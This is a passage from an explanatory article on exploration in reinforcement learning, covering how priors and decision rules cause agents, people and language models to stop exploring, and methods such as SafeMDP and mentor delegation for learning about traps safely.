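Changing the universal machine raises the bound on a forecaster's errors by at most a constant, and by that measure the dogmatic prior is a small change. Any sequence is at least $\varepsilon/2$ times as probable under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$, so switching from $\xi$ to $\xi'$ adds at most $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$ bits to a forecaster's total log loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is less than eight bits, however long the sequence. But the same switch can make an agent lose almost all its reward forever.

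The same bound holds for the agent's forecasts of what it observes. But the agent's reward also depends on what it expects from actions it never takes, and mistakes in those expectations never produce forecasting errors.

This also undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring agents by their expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same prior as the test. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different universal prior, and that a policy of doing nothing gets almost the maximum score when the test uses certain universal priors.

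The indifference prior makes every policy equally good for an agent that lives for exactly $m$ steps. Suppose the agent has two buttons. Every program on the machine that defines this prior begins with a key of $m$ random bits, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the two buttons before passing the agent's choice to the environment. All keys are equally likely, so the agent can't use what a button did at step 10 to predict what it will do at step 11. It expects the same reward from either button, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

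The indifference prior is a much larger change than the dogmatic one. The key adds $m$ bits to every program, so for a life of 1,000 steps it would make a forecaster's guarantee useless too. The indifference prior also stops working if the agent lives longer than $m$ steps, while the dogmatic prior has no such limit.

### Simulations in small mazes

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small approximations of AIXI and related agents that run in a web browser. In most of the experiments, the agent starts in the corner of a 10 × 10 maze and looks for a hidden dispenser, which gives 100 points on 75% of the steps the agent spends on its cell. The agent loses 1 point for each step it walks, and it sees only which neighbouring cells are walls. Before each action, it simulates 600 possible futures, typically six steps long, and it discounts future rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$. The usual comparison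 averages 50 runs of about 200 steps.

To imitate the dogmatic prior, Aslanides had the agent start with a high probability that the cells next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. Waiting in the corner lost it 1 point per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent never moved and never earned anything. This illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because Aslanides chose the prior to produce this behaviour. If the agent planned only the usual six steps ahead, it also ignored most of the reward the dispenser would eventually give, which may have added to its caution.

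In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) gave every agent an ordinary uniform prior, and the Bayesian agent had also more or less stopped exploring by step 150. In one larger maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

How much the agent explored depended on what its prior left uncertain. One prior specified the maze layout and left only the location of the single dispenser uncertain, so the agent stopped searching once it found the dispenser. Another prior treated each cell separately, which allowed for more dispensers, so the agent explored more. Aslanides found that the agent earned considerably less with this second prior, but the 2017 paper reports that it earned significantly more. It is therefore unclear from these experiments which prior is better for this task.

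A preference for simple hypotheses helped an agent explore one maze but kept it from exploring another. Aslanides tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis it has not ruled out about where a reward dispenser is, with locations near the starting corner counting as simpler. When the dispenser gave a reward on every step, this agent checked the nearby cells in order and found it well before the Bayesian agent, which tended to go deep into the maze and leave nearby cells unchecked. When the dispenser gave a reward only 75% of the time, the same agent stayed on its first cell for the whole run, because no number of steps without a reward could rule out a dispenser there, even though four such steps in a row would have a probability of only 0.4% if there were one.

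Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian agent, although it has an asymptotic guarantee that AIXI lacks. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. It would pick one possible location, go there and wait until its planning horizon ended, even though a few steps would have been enough to rule that location out.

Aslanides could not explain why two agents that ignore reward and look for unpredictable observations earned more than the Bayesian agent. The dispenser was the only source of randomness in the maze, so these two agents stayed on it once they had found it, but the Bayesian agent should have done at least as well. Letting it simulate more than three times as many futures did not help. Part of the explanation may be that all the runs used the same maze. A Bayes-optimal agent earns the most on average over all possible positions of the dispenser, but another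 agent can earn more in a particular maze.

### Natural priors and forced exploration

Nobody would deliberately choose a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind theirs are unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists.

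Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some reference machine can simulate each other with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to choosing the reference machine. The test also seems too weak to exclude the dogmatic machine, judging by their own figures. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only seven bits to run ordinary programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe little more than the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, so it is short whenever $\pi$ is simple.

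Even a perfect definition of naturalness would not settle what the agent should do about the door. Two reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the door is 50% or 70% likely to be good, and that difference is enough to reverse the decision.

Designers can instead make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. BayesExp does this with a threshold for exploring that falls over time, and it is guaranteed to be weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine defines its prior. Optimistic agents are simpler and, like R-MAX, act as if the best possibility they have not ruled out were true. Cohen and colleagues note that optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality in a restricted set of environments.

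These methods would help the agent that gave up on button 1 too soon. In the door example, they do badly if the agent has good reason to be cautious. The table shows what each agent does when $p$ is only 0.1.

| Agent | Behaviour at the door |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Never opens it |
| Thompson sampling | Opens it with probability 0.1 each time it draws a hypothesis |
| BayesExp | Opens it once its threshold is below what it expects to learn from the door |
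| Optimistic | Opens it at once |

Staying with the known option teaches the agent nothing about the door, so $p$ remains at 0.1. Thompson sampling therefore has a 90% chance of opening the door within 22 draws. All the agents except the Bayes-optimal one eventually go through the door, and would do so for any $p$ above 0. If the prior is accurate, they then earn an average of 0.1 per step instead of the 0.6 they could have kept. Leike and Hutter criticize BayesExp for the same reason, since it has to take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

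This kind of exploration is therefore a good remedy when mistakes do little harm, but the agent needs a prior to judge whether they do. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) has a Bayesian agent defer to a mentor when its expected value falls low enough, but the paper's guarantee still depends on how much prior weight the agent gives the true environment.

### The cost of finding the best action

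An agent with a good prior still has to work out which action is best under it. No program can compute AIXI's best action exactly. As Leike and Hutter point out, a program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward by storing AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a table. However, someone would first have to find those actions.

The problem is hard even with a short list of hypotheses. Suppose $n$ hypotheses are equally likely, and each button works under some of them. The agent may press $k$ buttons. Afterwards it gets a reward of 1 forever if any of them worked, and 0 forever if none did. If the agent knew which hypothesis was true, it could press a button that works. Since it doesn't, it has to find the $k$ buttons that together cover the most hypotheses.

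This is the maximum-coverage problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With 100 buttons and 20 presses, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ combinations. But if the agent always picks the button that covers the most hypotheses not yet covered, its chance of success is at least 63% of the best possible.

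In the AIXIjs simulations, planning took up well over 99% of the running time. Choosing each action takes about 1.8 million elementary operations in the worst case, with 100 possible positions for the dispenser, five available actions and 600 simulated futures of six steps. Thompson sampling plans for one position at a time, so it needs about a hundredth as many operations.

Shortcuts in planning add their own inductive bias. Suppose an agent plans only six steps ahead. If the good door gave no reward for the first ten steps and 1 per step after that, the agent would stay out even if it were certain the door was good. If the bad door gave a reward of 1 per step for the first ten steps and 0 after that, the agent would go in even if it were certain the door was bad.

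## When a wrong early conclusion ends the search

A learning trap can form even when each mistake does little harm. It begins when a learner draws too broad a conclusion from a few bad outcomes and then avoids everything the conclusion covers.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called the resulting bias the hot stove effect. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and change, which observers usually attribute to character. Denrell and March explored whether ordinary learning from experience could produce the same behaviour.

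Suppose 70% of the lunches at a café are good, worth +1 to a customer, and 30% are bad, worth −1. The average lunch is worth 0.4, and eating at home is worth 0. A thousand people try the café, and each keeps going until their total falls below zero. After the first lunch, 300 stop going. About 129 more stop later, after a bad run, and the other 571 stay and learn that the average is about 0.4. Everybody remembers their lunches accurately, but the average opinion among the thousand is about −0.1, so the café seems worse than eating at home.

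If only 30% of the lunches were good, all thousand customers would leave, after an average of 2.5 lunches. Customers who underrate a café stop going, so unlike those who overrate it, they don't find out that they were wrong. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an option less often after bad results but don't give it up. Their low estimates rest on less data than their high ones.

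The customers go wrong because their decision rule ignores how many good lunches they could still have if the first one was bad luck, not because they have a prior against the café. The effect has been harder to find in people than the arithmetic suggests. Rich and Gureckis (2015) note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that it has been surprisingly difficult to produce in experiments with a single unpredictable option.

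### Bees that sting

Rich and Gureckis found a stronger version in which chance plays no part. Participants played beekeepers who visited one hive after another. The bees came in 16 varieties, which differed in four features: two or six legs, stripes or spots, single or double wings, and antennae or none. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as stripes and double wings. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, harvesting from dangerous ones lost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

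Suppose a participant collects honey from some spotted bees and then a striped, double-winged bee stings her. The rule "striped bees sting" fits everything she has seen. If she now avoids all striped bees, she also avoids the single-winged ones, which are friendly. She keeps getting honey from the spotted bees and is never stung again, so her results stay consistent with her rule.

Her rule is also fairly profitable. Over 16 hives, one of each variety, it earns 16 cents. The true rule would earn 24, and harvesting every hive would lose 16.

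In the 2015 experiment, 101 people each visited 64 hives. One group learned what was in a hive only if they harvested from it, while the other also learned what was in the hives they avoided. In a later test without feedback, the group that had seen every outcome chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the group that had seen only its own harvests. The harvest-only group's choices also agreed more closely with a one-feature rule (83% against 74%). Someone who followed the true rule perfectly would agree with a one-feature rule 75% of the time, so random errors alone don't explain the harvest-only group's 83%.

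Over the first 16 hives, the participants who had to harvest to learn anything harvested more than the others did, so they did not start out too cautious. Unlike an agent with the dogmatic prior, they explored, but they stopped too soon.

### Why attention makes the trap

Rich and Gureckis used a simulated learner to look for the cause. It attends more to features that have so far separated good outcomes from bad ones, and most major theories of how people learn categories assume something similar. The learner persistently avoided some of the friendly prospects when it saw only the results of its own choices, but quickly reached the best possible score when it saw every outcome.

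The amount of data did not explain the difference. A third version of the learner got feedback as often as the trapped one, but on prospects picked at random, and it developed no lasting bias. The trapped learner lacked feedback on exactly the prospects that contradicted its rule.

Turning off the shifts of attention also removed the trap, although the learner then took longer to avoid bad prospects. But when every outcome was visible, the learner did worse without these shifts because it generalised too widely from the bad prospects. This inductive bias therefore helped when the learner could see every outcome, but did harm when it saw only the outcomes of prospects it had chosen to try.

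### How many people it catches, and what helps

In Rich and Gureckis's 2018 experiments, only about 20% of participants learned the two-feature rule, while about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. Two other teams have successfully repeated the work with new participants. Ostrowski and colleagues (2023) compared how closely the two feedback groups followed a one-feature rule and found a gap of 0.46 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than Rich and Gureckis's 0.60.

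The trap also persisted despite most attempts to prevent it. Hayes, Young and colleagues report that giving each bee unique features, so that people would be less inclined to group it with others, did not help. Neither did random outcomes or hiding some of the features. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) found that frequent losses weakened the trap.

Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, let trapped learners watch a partner who used the best rule. This helped a significant number escape, but most stayed trapped, mainly because they had trouble working out the rule from the partner's choices. For example, a learner who sees the partner harvest from a striped bee can tell that the partner expects honey, but still has to realize that the reason is the bee's single wings.

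The choices of the trapped beekeepers in the 2015 game are not enough to show whether they were too sure of their rule or too unwilling to test it. After the first 16 hives, 12 of the remaining 48 contain friendly bees that a participant following the one-feature rule would avoid. If one harvest is enough to show whether all such bees are friendly, a success is worth 24 cents over the rest of the game and a failure costs 10. The test is therefore worth making if the chance of success is above 29%. At the last such hive, nothing learned can be used again, so the chance has to be above 83%. A participant who avoids these bees early on either gives them less than a 29% chance of being friendly or is not counting what she could gain later from the answer.

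### Children who pay to find out

Liquin and Gopnik separated the two explanations by asking people for their predictions. They used a simpler version of the task, with 16 blocks that had spots or stripes in black or white. Three of the four kinds were "zaffs", which lit up a happy face on a machine and earned one sticker or star. The fourth kind lit up a sad face and took away two. People could put a block away without losing anything, but they learned nothing from doing so. Of 42 adults in the first study, 10% ended with the correct rule and 69% with a one-feature rule.

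A later study compared 64 children with 45 adults. For each of the first four blocks, the players chose whether to try it and then guessed whether it was a zaff, before seeing any result.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of trying a block they expected to cost them | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Share of zaffs tried over the whole game | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Stickers or stars at the end | 8.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

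Children and adults made similar guesses, but children were much more willing to try a block they expected to be bad. Nearly all the children could say beforehand that a bad block would lose them two stickers. This suggests that children and adults differed in their decision rule rather than their prior, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference in expectations.

The children were also more likely to end with the correct rule. The number of blocks a player tried strongly predicted whether they did, and once Liquin and Gopnik accounted for it, age made no detectable difference. Only the zaffs that shared either a colour or a pattern with the bad block mattered, because a one-feature rule would wrongly reject one of these two kinds. The comparison was imperfect because the children played in person, with the blocks they had tried sorted in front of them, while the adults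 played online.

Some children may have remembered which kinds of block worked without expecting the pattern to apply to new kinds. When the players judged blocks with a new background colour, children were not significantly more likely than adults to apply the correct rule.

The youngest children earned 2.4 fewer rewards than the adults (stickers for children, stars for adults). A player who knows the correct rule earns one more reward every four blocks than a player who uses a one-feature rule, so a child who learned the correct rule would need about ten more blocks to make up the difference. This assumes the child would then use the rule as consistently as adults use theirs, which the youngest children did not do. Their exploration lost them more rewards than it gained in a game of 16 blocks, but could have produced a net gain in a longer one.

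### Language models choosing among buttons

A language model can act as an agent without any change to its weights if the prompt describes the task and records what has happened so far. The model may misread this record, which is another possible cause of under-exploration.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons to choose from. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In some prompts, the researchers hinted that the model should explore, replaced the list of past presses with each button's average reward, or asked the model to reason before answering.

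The researchers looked for runs in which the agent never pressed the best button in the last 50 of 100 presses. Such an agent has probably stopped collecting the data that could change its conclusion about which button is best. The table compares GPT-4 with three simple algorithms. Greedy tries each button once, then always presses the one with the best average so far. UCB adds a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried.

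| Agent | Runs that drop the best button | Presses on the best-looking button |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Greedy | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, with reasoning | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-4, with averages | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, with a hint to explore | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4, with all three | 0% | 69% |

Each GPT-4 row is based on only ten runs, so the differences between 50% and 70% mean little. But none of the three changes helped on its own, and the prompt that combined them, which also included a second reminder to reason, was the only one that succeeded in any of the experiments on this problem. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

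With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button about as often as the greedy algorithm did, but it pressed the best-looking button only about half the time, so greedy choices alone don't explain its failures. Giving it each button's average reward made it almost perfectly greedy, which did not solve the problem. When the researchers asked it for a probability for each button and used those probabilities to pick each press at random, GPT-4 never stopped pressing the best button, but it kept pressing all five at similar rates, which lowered its reward.

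Rewards over 100 presses can hide the problem. The median run with the basic prompt earned more than the median run of Thompson sampling, because runs that happened to find the best button early stayed with it. Over 500 presses, more than 60% of the runs with the basic prompt stopped pressing the best button, and the average reward with that prompt fell well below that of Thompson sampling.

The way the history was presented seems to have contributed. In a longer test with 40 runs of 200 presses, GPT-4 dropped the best button in 3% of runs with the successful prompt, and replacing the averages with the full list raised this to 12%. The difference is about four runs, which is weak evidence by itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a summary is easy to write for five buttons, but not for tasks in which an agent tries each option only a few times. The experiments did not measure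 what GPT-4 believed about the buttons it neglected, so they do not rule out its prior as a cause.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, an openly available model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons, 50 presses and room to reason in writing, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the larger two tried 6.5. They did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten presses. Without written reasoning, every model tried only about a quarter of the buttons. If the order in which a model tries buttons is unrelated to their rewards, a model that tries 6.5 of the ten on average has a 35% chance of never trying the best one.

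The smallest model also had the simpler fault of copying repeated actions. When the researchers gave it histories in which one action appeared many times, it chose that action again 96% of the time, regardless of the reward, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this copying comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue the patterns in a text. This inductive bias makes the repetitions in a history matter more than its content.

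The larger model's problem was its decision rule. The models correctly worked out what to do 87% of the time, but even then they chose the greedy action in 64% of cases.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. The training credited each press with the rewards that followed it, so a press that earned no immediate reward could still count as good if it led to better choices later. The trained models explored more and acted on their reasoning more often, though their exploration was still not optimal.

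These percentages describe the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and models from 2024 that were limited by default to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, per decision. Schmied and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning helped, and newer models reason at much greater length. GPT-6 Astra finished most levels of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people, which would be hard for an agent that stopped exploring after its first few moves. But the screen in those games usually shows what an action did, whereas a button that gives a reward 60% of the time can fail twice in a row, and an agent has to try it again anyway. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still distinguishes tasks in which a good prompt is enough from those in which a model needs the explicit structure of an exploration algorithm.

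The bee task could separate the possible causes in a current model. One copy of the model would see only the results of its own harvests, and another would see equally many results from hives picked at random. If only the first copy settled on a one-feature rule, the cause would be its choice of hives. Giving the first copy the same history as a table of totals would test the effect of presentation. Asking it before each hive how likely a sting was, as Liquin and Gopnik asked the children about their blocks, would show whether it avoided friendly bees because it rated a sting as nearly certain or because the expected benefit of checking was too small. The experimenters would need to disguise the task, since the model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

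## Learning what is dangerous without trying it

An agent can correct a wrong belief about a harmless option by trying it again. If trying an option might be fatal, the agent has to learn about it from other sources, such as similar places it can visit safely or a mentor who already knows how to avoid the danger. It also needs an assumption that links this information to the danger. Methods for learning about traps differ mainly in this assumption, and each fails when its assumption is false.

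### Working outwards from a safe place

Suppose a rover sinks for good wherever the ground's firmness is below 0.3, and firmness changes by at most 0.1 per metre. At the start, its sensor reads 0.8 with an error of at most 0.1, so the firmness there is at least 0.7. Ground four metres away must then have a firmness of at least $0.7 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.3$, so the rover can safely drive that far. If the sensor reads 0.6 there, the firmness is at least 0.5, and the rover can go two metres further. The rover learns where to stop without driving onto ground where it would sink.

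Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, present an algorithm called SafeMDP that does this with noisy measurements. Let $l(s')$ be a lower confidence limit on the safety value of a state $s'$ that the agent already counts as safe. Let $h$ be the lowest acceptable value, $d$ the distance between two states and $L$ the fastest rate at which safety can change. SafeMDP certifies a new state $s$ if some such $s'$ satisfies

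$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \;\ge\; h .$$

The confidence limits come from a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions. Here it makes nearby states likely to have similar values.

A state can pass this test and still be a trap. For example, the floor of a crater can be firm but surrounded by steep sides. SafeMDP therefore lets the agent enter a state only if there is also a route back to the earlier safe states through certified states. To check this, the agent must know in advance where every action leads. It also needs at least one safe state to start from.

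With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never visits an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. What it could safely reach is the largest region that any algorithm could certify from the same start without visiting an unsafe state, which excludes a safe plateau that can only be reached by crossing soft ground. The guarantee covers only how much of the region the agent explores, not how much reward it earns.

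Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. It contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the simulated rover could not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version that did not plan return routes soon got stuck. Another version planned return routes but ignored slopes, and it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.

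The settings in this test were less strict than the theorem requires. The confidence intervals extended only about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. If the model's uncertainties are right, the true value falls below the interval about 8% of the time. For the same terrain model, the theorem's formula for 95% confidence would make the intervals more than 100 times wider. The researchers also tuned the smoothness settings to this terrain. They set the steepest allowed slope at 25°, although the rover could manage 30°. The run is good evidence that the method can work in practice, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to this run.

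If the assumed rate of change is too low, SafeMDP can certify a trap as safe. At a hidden edge where firmness drops by 0.5 within a metre, the rover in the first example would drive on, and its earlier readings might have given no sign of the edge. Assuming a rate of 0.5 per metre would avoid this, but then the first reading would guarantee a firmness of only 0.2 one metre away, so on a grid of one-metre cells the rover would never move. Large state spaces are also a problem, because the number of measurements in the theorem grows at least in proportion to the number of safely reachable states. Later work cited in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) addresses safe exploration for non-linear control systems.

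### The expanding safety envelope

An agent can also learn about distant dangers from safe observations, if its hypotheses connect the two. Kosoy has proposed one such method, which she calls the expanding safety envelope. Every hypothesis in the prior comes with a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. For each state, the list must include at least one action that is best in the long run. The agent begins with the actions that are safe under every hypothesis, and takes them at random until it has learned how the environment responds to them. It then discards the hypotheses that do not fit. More actions may now be safe under all the remaining hypotheses, so it repeats the process with the longer list.

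Suppose a robot has to press one of two switches, and the wrong one would destroy it. Under hypothesis A, a meter reads high and the left switch is deadly. Under hypothesis B, the meter reads low and the right switch is deadly. Reading the meter is safe under both, so the robot reads it, rules out one hypothesis and presses the safe switch. Now add hypothesis C, under which the meter reads high and the right switch is deadly. After a high reading, A and C both remain. Neither switch is safe under both, so the robot can only keep reading the meter.

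One can check in advance whether the procedure will get stuck like this, and the check stays manageable as the numbers of states and hypotheses grow. By contrast, deciding whether any algorithm could learn under a given prior is NP-hard. But Kosoy left open what regret bounds the procedure has. The procedure also depends entirely on the lists. If the true hypothesis is missing, or its list includes a deadly action, the agent may take a deadly action while certain that it is safe.

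Kosoy also suggests a more general rule: be optimistic about doubts that can be resolved with little loss and pessimistic about those that can only be resolved with great loss. Optimistic agents such as R-MAX do well without traps because they can act differently once they find out they were wrong, but in a trap they find out too late to recover. SafeMDP follows a version of Kosoy's rule, using the lower confidence limit to decide where the agent may go and the upper limit to decide which measurements might expand the area it can safely explore.

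The rule also covers mistakes that an agent could undo only by taking a large loss, which Kosoy calls quasi-traps. She claims only that the rule might be a good enough approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour.

### Delegating to a mentor

People often know which actions are dangerous but can't write that knowledge down. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can therefore hand any decision to a mentor and then see what the mentor did and what happened next.

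The mentor must never take an action that loses long-run value, and in every state it must take a best long-run action with probability above some number $\epsilon$. It can otherwise perform poorly. For example, with ten slot machines and no traps, a mentor who plays at random qualifies for any $\epsilon$ below 1/10.

The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the mentor. It then works in intervals:

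1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and adopts the policy that is best under that hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it goes ahead.
3. If even one hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates. The mentor's choice then eliminates any hypothesis under which the mentor would never have made it.
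4. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

Regret here is relative to the best policy, so the agent can do far better than its mentor. With rewards scaled as before, regret is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten, and the agent needs about ten times as many delegations.

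This is a finite-sample guarantee, but only a very long-lived agent benefits from it. The full bound is

$$C\left[N^6 \ln N\left(\frac1\epsilon + K\right)(b+1)\right]^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $b$ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $b = 9$, the factor in front of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ is $134C$. Even if $C$ were 1, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ would have to exceed 320 million steps before the bound ruled anything out. Doubling the number of hypotheses nearly triples the factor. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon.

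A careless mentor can teach an agent that a dangerous action is safe. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a trap, and the mentor takes it once without harm. The agent discards every hypothesis under which the mentor avoids that action, and from then on treats it as safe. If the agent takes the action 100 times, it has a 63% chance of ending in the trap.

### Asking when there is something to learn

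After showing that asymptotically optimal agents destroy or incapacitate themselves, Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee has one prior over all computable environments and another over policies the mentor might follow, and it does not need a short list of hypotheses.

Mentee decides when to hand control to its mentor much as Inq decides when to explore. The more it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor by doing so for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

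Mentee again has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. If its horizon stays bounded, its value also becomes at least as high as the mentor's. By then Mentee can correctly predict how well the mentor's policy would do and how well its own is doing, so it does not keep following a policy that is noticeably worse.

Both results are asymptotic guarantees that don't specify a number of steps. They also compare Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position, so Mentee can still satisfy them when stuck in a trap. Cohen and colleagues state that only the exploration is safe, since Mentee may still enter a trap on its own judgment if it generalises badly.

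Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 maze where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Entering a trap gave a reward of −30 on every later step. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 on 75% of steps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. It asked the mentor for help on about 7% of steps.

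The comparison with the other three agents was one-sided, because they had no mentor and their exploration rules drove them into the traps. A Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor would have been a better comparison. Mentee's prior gave each cell a one in four chance of being a trap, so entering an unknown cell had an expected reward of about −7 per step. An agent with that prior and no mentor would probably have stayed near the start and earned nothing. In that case, the caution would come from the prior, and the mentor would contribute by showing which cells were safe to cross.

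Cohen and colleagues also considered letting a mentor veto the agent's actions instead of choosing them. They would prefer this if the mentor could reliably recognise danger, since the agent would then need fewer corrections. But a mentor may have avoided a deadly sequence of actions only because it was complicated and never came to mind, and so might not recognise it when an agent began to carry it out.

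### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues prove a result with a definite rate for an agent that may never see the same state twice. The agent cannot observe its reward and learns only from what the mentor does when asked. Regret compares the agent with the mentor starting from the same situation, so it includes everything the agent loses in a trap the mentor would have avoided.

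The result rests on an assumption called local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For any two states,

$$\left|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\right| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

An agent in state $s$ that copies what the mentor did in a similar state $s'$ takes little extra risk. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably call for the same treatment. If $L$ is 0.01 per millimetre, applying the doctor's answer for the first spot to the second adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

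The agent records each state in which it asked the mentor for help because the state was unfamiliar, along with the mentor's answer. In each new state, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time to improve the learning algorithm. The agent does not need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure distances to earlier states.

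The proof turns an ordinary prediction algorithm into a safe agent in three reductions.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and hears the right answer every time. Now let it hear the answer on only $k$ of $T$ steps, chosen at random. Its expected number of mistakes is at most $T/k$ times the number it would make on $k$ steps with constant feedback. If it would make 20 mistakes there and hears a tenth of the answers, it makes at most 200 overall.
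2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** The agent acts on a wrong proposal only if the mentor took the same action within a distance $\varepsilon$. By local generalisation, each such mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. With 200 mistakes and $L\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the total added risk is at most 2%.
3. **From few catastrophes to high reward.** The second reduction holds for any definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. One can therefore apply it to the chance that the agent drifts into worse states than the mentor would reach. If the bound on the total added risk is $R$, the agent's regret over $T$ steps is at most $(T+1)R$.

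The second reduction limits the agent's total risk over its life. This total goes to zero as the lifespan $T$ grows, because the agent sets a smaller $\varepsilon$ when $T$ is larger. Limiting only the average risk per step would not be enough, since an agent with a tiny risk at every step would still end up in a trap if it lived long enough.

If states are points in $n$ dimensions, regret and the number of questions both grow as

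$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Both are sublinear, so the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero. The table shows how slowly this happens if every constant is 1 and there are no logarithms.

| Dimensions | Regret per step, and share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until both fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ |
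| 2 | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

The rate is so slow because the agent has to cover the space with recorded states. With a spacing of 0.1, a unit interval takes about ten states, a unit square about 100 and a ten-dimensional cube about ten billion. Traps do not seem to cause the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues point out that a regret bound Ortner and Ryabko published in 2012 has exactly the same exponent, although it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake. In both cases, the rate is slow because the agent learns about an unlimited number of states through similarity alone. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of examples collected beforehand could improve their bounds considerably.

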